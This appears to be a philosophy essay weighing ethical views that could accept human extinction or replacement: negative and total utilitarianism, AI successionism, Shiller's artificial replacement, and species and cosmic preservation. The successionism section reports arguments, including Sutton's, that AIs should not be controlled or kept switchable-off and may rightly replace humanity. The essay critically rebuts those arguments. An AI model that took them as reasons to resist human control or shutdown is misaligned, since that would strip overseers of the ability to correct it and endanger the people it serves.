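Negative utilitarians aim only to reduce suffering, or give that priority over increasing happiness. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to replace the aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. If people go on living, some will certainly suffer before they die. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering, so on the negative view the ruler has a duty to use it.

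This became known as the world destruction argument. Knutsson traces it to Ingemar Hedenius, who published it in Swedish in 1955, before Smart, as an objection to his own view that no amount of good can make up for certain evils. The argument also applies to very happy worlds. If everyone lived in paradise but someone would eventually have a mild headache, a strict negative utilitarian would still have to kill everyone.

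Less strict versions count happiness too, but give suffering more weight. To see what difference this makes, suppose someone could leave humans alone, kill everyone painlessly, or replace everyone with beings who have both more happiness and more suffering.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave humans alone | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
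| Replace everyone | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

A total utilitarian would rank replacement first and killing everyone last, while a strict negative utilitarian would reverse that order. Neither thinks leaving humans alone is best. But if nobody could destroy the world, the negative utilitarian would defend us against the replacements.

Now let each unit of suffering count w times as much as a unit of happiness. Humans are then worth 100 − 20w and the replacements 1,000 − 400w. Replacement is best if w is below about 2.4, leaving humans alone is best if w is between about 2.4 and 5, and killing everyone is best if w is above 5. So a utilitarian who gives suffering moderate priority may leave humans alone when those at either extreme would not. This result depends on how much the replacements suffer. If they had 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering, replacement would be best at any weight, and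 even a strict negative utilitarian would think it as good as an empty universe.

### Is total utilitarianism any less violent?

Many philosophers who reject negative utilitarianism because of the world destruction argument prefer total utilitarianism. Knutsson thinks this is inconsistent, because total utilitarianism requires killing everyone in cases like Suboptimal Earth. Tännsjö, who seems to endorse that argument against negative utilitarianism, hopes that blissful robots will take our place.

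Knutsson argues only that the world destruction argument gives us no reason to prefer total utilitarianism or similar theories over negative utilitarianism. This is not a defence of negative utilitarianism, so someone who thinks killing is wrong even when it has the best results can accept his argument and reject both theories.

A total utilitarian might reply that their theory requires killing everyone in fewer situations than the negative view does. But Knutsson points out that there is no obvious way to count possible situations, and that the negative view sometimes forbids a massacre that the total view requires. The replacement in the table is an example, because it would cause 20 times as much suffering as leaving humans alone.

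Total utilitarianism can also favour killing everyone without replacing them, if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. Knutsson thinks life on Earth already goes terribly for most sentient beings. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Both gave negative scores to pigs (−2 and −5) and caged hens (−8 and −7) and positive scores to beef cattle (6 and 2), but they disagreed about chickens raised for meat (3 and −8). Even if the lower scores are right, they are weak evidence about the distant future, which matters most to a total utilitarian. Closing the farms would also be better than killing everyone, if it were possible.

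Carl Shulman thinks negative utilitarianism is further from what other people value. In his exchange with Knutsson, he argued that it doesn't treat any life, or any part of one, as good in itself, however much the person values their own life. It also gives no positive weight to our descendants' lives. Knutsson denied that negative utilitarianism does worse in cases that involve killing everyone.

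They may both be right, because a theory can have worse implications even if its followers' aims conflict less with everyone else's. On the conflict of aims, Shulman has the better case for now. A strict negative utilitarian would need only a weapon like the one Smart imagined, whereas a total utilitarian would also need something better to replace us with. Until that exists, a total utilitarian who expects the future to be good has a very strong reason to keep us alive, since nobody else from Earth could settle the galaxies. Much of this difference would disappear if engineers learned to build super-beneficiaries.

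### Could people who want less suffering accept space colonisation?

Someone who cares mainly about suffering has reason to fear an expanding civilisation. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2011) estimates about a 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented. The estimate excludes happiness and any compromise that might make colonisation more humane.

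Tomasik's main reason is that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured the rest could run vastly more minds, and unless very few of them suffered, total suffering would probably rise. Colonists might spread wild animals to other planets or simulate them, and most wild animals die in pain soon after birth. An AI might simulate wars to plan for them, or contain processes similar enough to our pain to count as suffering. Colonists could also rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has found any, whereas we know life from Earth can suffer.

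Even if an AI killed us first, that might not reduce suffering. Tomasik considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a standard example of an AI with a pointless goal. Such an AI might still experiment on sentient creatures and build sentient robots to run its factories.

Aliens complicate the calculation, because they might use the same galaxies if we don't. Suppose colonisation by aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering, and colonisation guided by human values would cause half as much. Tomasik supposes that there is an even chance that human values lose control of the process, with results as bad as those of alien colonisation. The expected suffering if we colonise space is then

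0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

On these assumptions, colonisation would reduce suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75%. Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident.

He still doesn't want people who share his concerns to fight colonisation. He expects that someone will develop the technology anyway, and that its developers will end up with most of the power. He would rather let the developers settle space in exchange for safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife or running simulations that contain suffering. For instance, if a campaign against colonisation had a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering, it would prevent 1% of it in expectation. A deal with a 20% chance of halving the suffering would prevent 10%.

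Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful players used strategies that ruled out betraying first. Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce suffering should cooperate unless the other side shows no concern for suffering, and should then retaliate until it does. But that advice works only while the two sides keep dealing with each other. Nobody could retaliate against probes already on their way to other galaxies, so the safeguards would have to be built into the probes.

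A total utilitarian should have to give up much less under this deal than many other colonisers would, because suffering already counts against the total. The two sides would still disagree about minds, like the replacements in the table, whose suffering makes a much larger amount of happiness possible. If engineers could build equally efficient minds that never suffered, the two sides would have nothing left to disagree about outside the human reserve.

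### What if intelligence matters more than happiness?

Successionists think it would be good or acceptable for artificial minds to take humanity's place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes them as people who see AI as our rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. They think AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even align them with human values, though not doing so might lead to our extinction.

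Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, is one of the best-known people to express such views. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that our understanding, intelligence and consciousness can "go on without meat humans". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the magazine that this was "playing dice with humanity's future" and he thought it should be a crime.

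Sutton also compares AIs to children in a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Parents wouldn't want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing, so he questions why we assume we should control AIs. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

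The comparison with children is a good reason not to mistreat AIs that can feel, but a much weaker reason to let them kill us. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, but they don't usually accept being murdered by them, and we restrain adults who try to kill people even though those adults were once somebody's children. People can also object to being killed without thinking that their DNA is sacred.

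Others put more weight on evolution or physics. According to Elon Musk, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans over digital life, though this account is second-hand. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start the effective accelerationism movement, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of life and intelligence that capture and use more energy. He thinks we should help this process along, and that the intelligence needn't be biological.

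These views can disagree with total utilitarianism about which futures are good. If AIs were brilliant but felt nothing, someone who valued only intelligence could welcome them as successors, while a hedonistic utilitarian would think they had no value. The utilitarian would also be pleased by a universe of butterfly experiences, which someone who valued only intelligence would object to. Sutton mentions consciousness as well as intelligence, so he may agree with the utilitarian that unfeeling successors would be a loss.

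Complexity is harder to defend as the thing that ultimately matters. Kolmogorov complexity, one standard measure, is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Random noise scores higher on this measure than a novel of the same length, because no program can compress it. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, has a similar problem, since a box of evenly mixed gas has more of it than the same box with the gas arranged into something interesting. A successionist could look for a measure on which minds score higher than noise, but to choose it they would need to explain why minds are valuable.

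A different problem with evolutionary fitness is that it depends on who wins. AIs would be fitter than us if they wiped us out, but we would be fitter if we survived by preventing anyone from building such AIs. Fitness therefore gives us no reason to step aside, and by the same standard a virus that outlived everyone would deserve equal approval.

It is also unclear how much influence successionists have, partly because people use similar language for very different views. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), the philosopher Émile P. Torres discusses a post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, but Musk didn't say in the post whether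 humans should survive.

Some people seem to accept displacement without wanting it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects AI to rule us permanently. The employee said he didn't prefer this outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying. In the interview *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Sun describes a small group with "successionist-lite" views, who are indifferent to whether AIs end up in charge or would even prefer it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has publicly taken the opposite position, saying that OpenAI wants to build tools that help people, "not entities to replace them" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*).

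*“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that the term successionism also obscures a larger group. Many people in Silicon Valley, it says, reject AI successors but want to merge with machines or upload their minds, which would also end our biological species. Someone who wants to upload their own mind presumably thinks they would survive. For a total utilitarian, only the resulting welfare counts, so whether the person would survive matters only for predicting how people will react.

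Someone who wants as much intelligence as possible would, like a total utilitarian, lose only a very small fraction of the total by leaving humans a small reserve. The two could also bargain over the remaining galaxies. If they each took half, each would get half of what they wanted. But if the same resources could fill every galaxy with minds 80% as happy as the happiest possible and 80% as intelligent as the most intelligent possible, each would get 80%.

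### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for human extinction without assuming total utilitarianism. It starts from the principle that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world if we can do so at comparatively little sacrifice to ourselves. Shiller thinks we may eventually be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose. In that case, he argues, we should bring about our own extinction so that Earth's resources can go to artificial beings with better lives.

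This principle sounds much more modest than the claim that we must always maximise total welfare. It doesn't require astronomical numbers, and it demands only small sacrifices from us, so it doesn't support killing people who want to live. The obvious way to follow it would be to stop having children and let the next generation be artificial.

One objection is that this would be a large sacrifice. Many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else, and others want their language or religion to continue after they die. Shiller's argument would be strongest if people could raise artificial children and love them as much as human ones, because that would remove much of the sacrifice.

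Another objection comes from strict person-affecting views, on which the human and artificial futures are incomparable. But those views also make it hard to explain why we should conserve the environment for future generations. Anyone who thinks we should conserve it needs another reason to exclude artificial people, such as the value of continuing human history.

Shiller's argument is about using Earth's resources, but it could still leave room for a human reserve on Earth. If artificial beings could live elsewhere, they could have good lives without our extinction. Replacing us on Earth would still make some future lives better, and a total utilitarian would have to count all of them. But someone who accepted only Shiller's principle could hold that the additional lives no longer justified what we would lose.

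### Should the human species survive at any cost?

Someone appalled by all this might conclude that human extinction is never acceptable. Baum and Owe describe the intuition that humanity is good despite its flaws and that losing it could be an immense catastrophe. They sympathise with this intuition, though they reject favouritism towards our species. One can value humanity without such favouritism, for instance because of its art and history, much as one might value an old forest more than a new plantation.

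The extreme version of the view gives our survival priority over any amount of welfare for other minds. Suppose that forcing a trillion digital minds to live in misery would lower the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, this would save eight lives in expectation, and the extreme view would require us to do it. Few of us would accept such a trade if the trillion minds were human, and under this view the only reason to treat digital minds differently is that they aren't human.

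This position also protects individuals less than one might expect, because the species could survive the deaths of everyone now alive if someone later raised new humans from stored embryos. Baum and Owe think the moral problem with replacement largely concerns the beings who exist when someone has to decide, whatever their species. For most of us, that concern matters at least as much as whether *Homo sapiens* continues.

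It is also unclear what counts as survival. Baum and Owe say that preserving humanity allows it to change but not to go extinct, and that the line between the two blurs if people upload their minds. If uploads count as human, a universe full of them and without biological humans would be a triumph for the species and might satisfy most of a total utilitarian's demands; otherwise, it would be the worst possible outcome.

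Whether a preservationist could accept a reserve depends on the risk of human extinction. A reserve around one star might satisfy them for a very long time, but it would have powerful neighbours. If letting the probes leave raised the risk from 10% to 10.1%, someone who gave survival absolute priority would refuse, even if the probes would create 10^58 happy lives. They would have to support settling other stars if that lowered the risk, as it eventually might, since the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable. A preservationist who gave survival great but limited weight could accept a slightly higher risk in return for, say, help preventing pandemics.

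### Should we leave the universe as it is?

A cosmic preservationist would object to filling the galaxies with happy minds even if every human survived. Baum and Owe trace one argument for this view to the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston, who sees value in natural processes even where there is no life. These processes created everything in the universe, including us. Others argue that it is parochial to judge distant planets by values developed on Earth.

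Baum and Owe reply that the universe changes constantly, so nobody could keep it in its current form forever. The most we could do is protect it from rapid and radical change by a civilisation from Earth. They doubt that this would be worthwhile everywhere. Earth seems far more valuable than any other known planet, and they can hardly imagine that turning it into a dead planet would be good. From this they conclude that turning dead planets into Earths would be good.

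This comparison isn't entirely fair to cosmic preservationists, who could oppose both changes because both interfere with nature. A better test is whether the universe would have been better if life had arisen naturally on more planets. If so, life adds value that dead planets lack, and a preservationist has to claim that keeping a planet untouched is worth more than all the life that could exist there. That is hard to believe about every planet in 20 billion galaxies, though it might be true of a few.

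Some preservationists might appeal to the beauty of other worlds. Baum and Owe point out that sufficiently advanced technology might make those worlds more beautiful. They also consider the objection that it would be arrogant to transform the universe while we are unsure what is valuable, and answer that every large decision involves some uncertainty. This uncertainty is a reason to wait and learn more, but not to leave the universe alone forever.

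A small human reserve wouldn't settle this dispute, because cosmic preservationists care about everything outside it. If they valued untouched galaxies in proportion to their number, splitting the galaxies equally with a total utilitarian would give each side only half of what it wanted. Agreement would be much easier if preservationists wanted only good examples of each kind of place, as national parks preserve examples of different landscapes. A total utilitarian would then lose 0.0001% of the attainable welfare by leaving one galaxy in a million untouched.

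### Which positions could make a deal?

Suppose a total utilitarian offered to leave humans the Milky Way and fill the other galaxies with happy, intelligent minds that could not suffer. This would give the utilitarian nearly everything they wanted if such minds produced happiness about as efficiently as hedonium. It could also satisfy people who value intelligence, and preservationists who would accept a small risk to humanity. Strict negative utilitarians would not object to the other galaxies, but would want to change the Milky Way, where all the remaining suffering would be. They might settle for a reserve in which medicine or genetic engineering had made severe suffering rare.

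Some deals would not protect us. A total utilitarian and a strict negative utilitarian could agree to kill everyone painlessly and fill the universe with minds that never suffer, which might be the best possible outcome by both their standards. Someone who cared only about the species might join them if they promised to raise a few humans later. People now alive can't rely on followers of any of these theories to represent them in a negotiation, so they would need enough power to negotiate for themselves.

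The negative utilitarian could instead join the cosmic preservationist in opposing colonisation. That alliance might not last if they found a planet full of suffering animals, because the negative utilitarian would want to intervene and the preservationist would want to leave the planet alone. Anyone who gave their aim absolute priority would also reject a compromise they thought put it at any additional risk, whatever the other side offered.

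| Position | What it values | Would it accept human extinction? | Would leaving humans a small reserve satisfy its opponents at little cost to it? | Which facts could change its verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The largest sum of welfare minus suffering | Yes, if this increased the sum | It could satisfy many people and would cost a tiny fraction of the total, but perhaps 10^47 lives if the reserve were the Milky Way | Whether AIs can have welfare, and whether humans could prevent or assist colonisation |
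| Strict negative utilitarianism | The least suffering | Yes, even if nobody replaced us | Only if people in the reserve suffered very little | Whether humans would spread suffering or prevent it, and whether aliens would take our place |
| Successionism based on intelligence, complexity or fitness | Minds or systems with more of the chosen quality | Yes, if our successors had more of it | Probably, if it values intelligence or complexity; fitness gives no clear answer | Whether AIs would surpass us, and for Sutton perhaps whether they would be conscious |
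| Shiller's artificial replacement | Better lives for future generations at a small cost to us | Yes, if artificial beings would have better lives | Probably, if artificial beings could live elsewhere | Whether artificial beings can have good lives, and how much we would lose by having no descendants |
| Preserving the human species at any cost | The survival of humanity | No | Yes, unless other minds made extinction more likely | Whether colonisation would raise or lower the risk of extinction |
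| Cosmic preservation | A universe that civilisation hasn't transformed | Possibly, since its aim doesn't depend on our survival | No, because its opponents want to use the rest of the universe | Whether aliens would transform the universe anyway |
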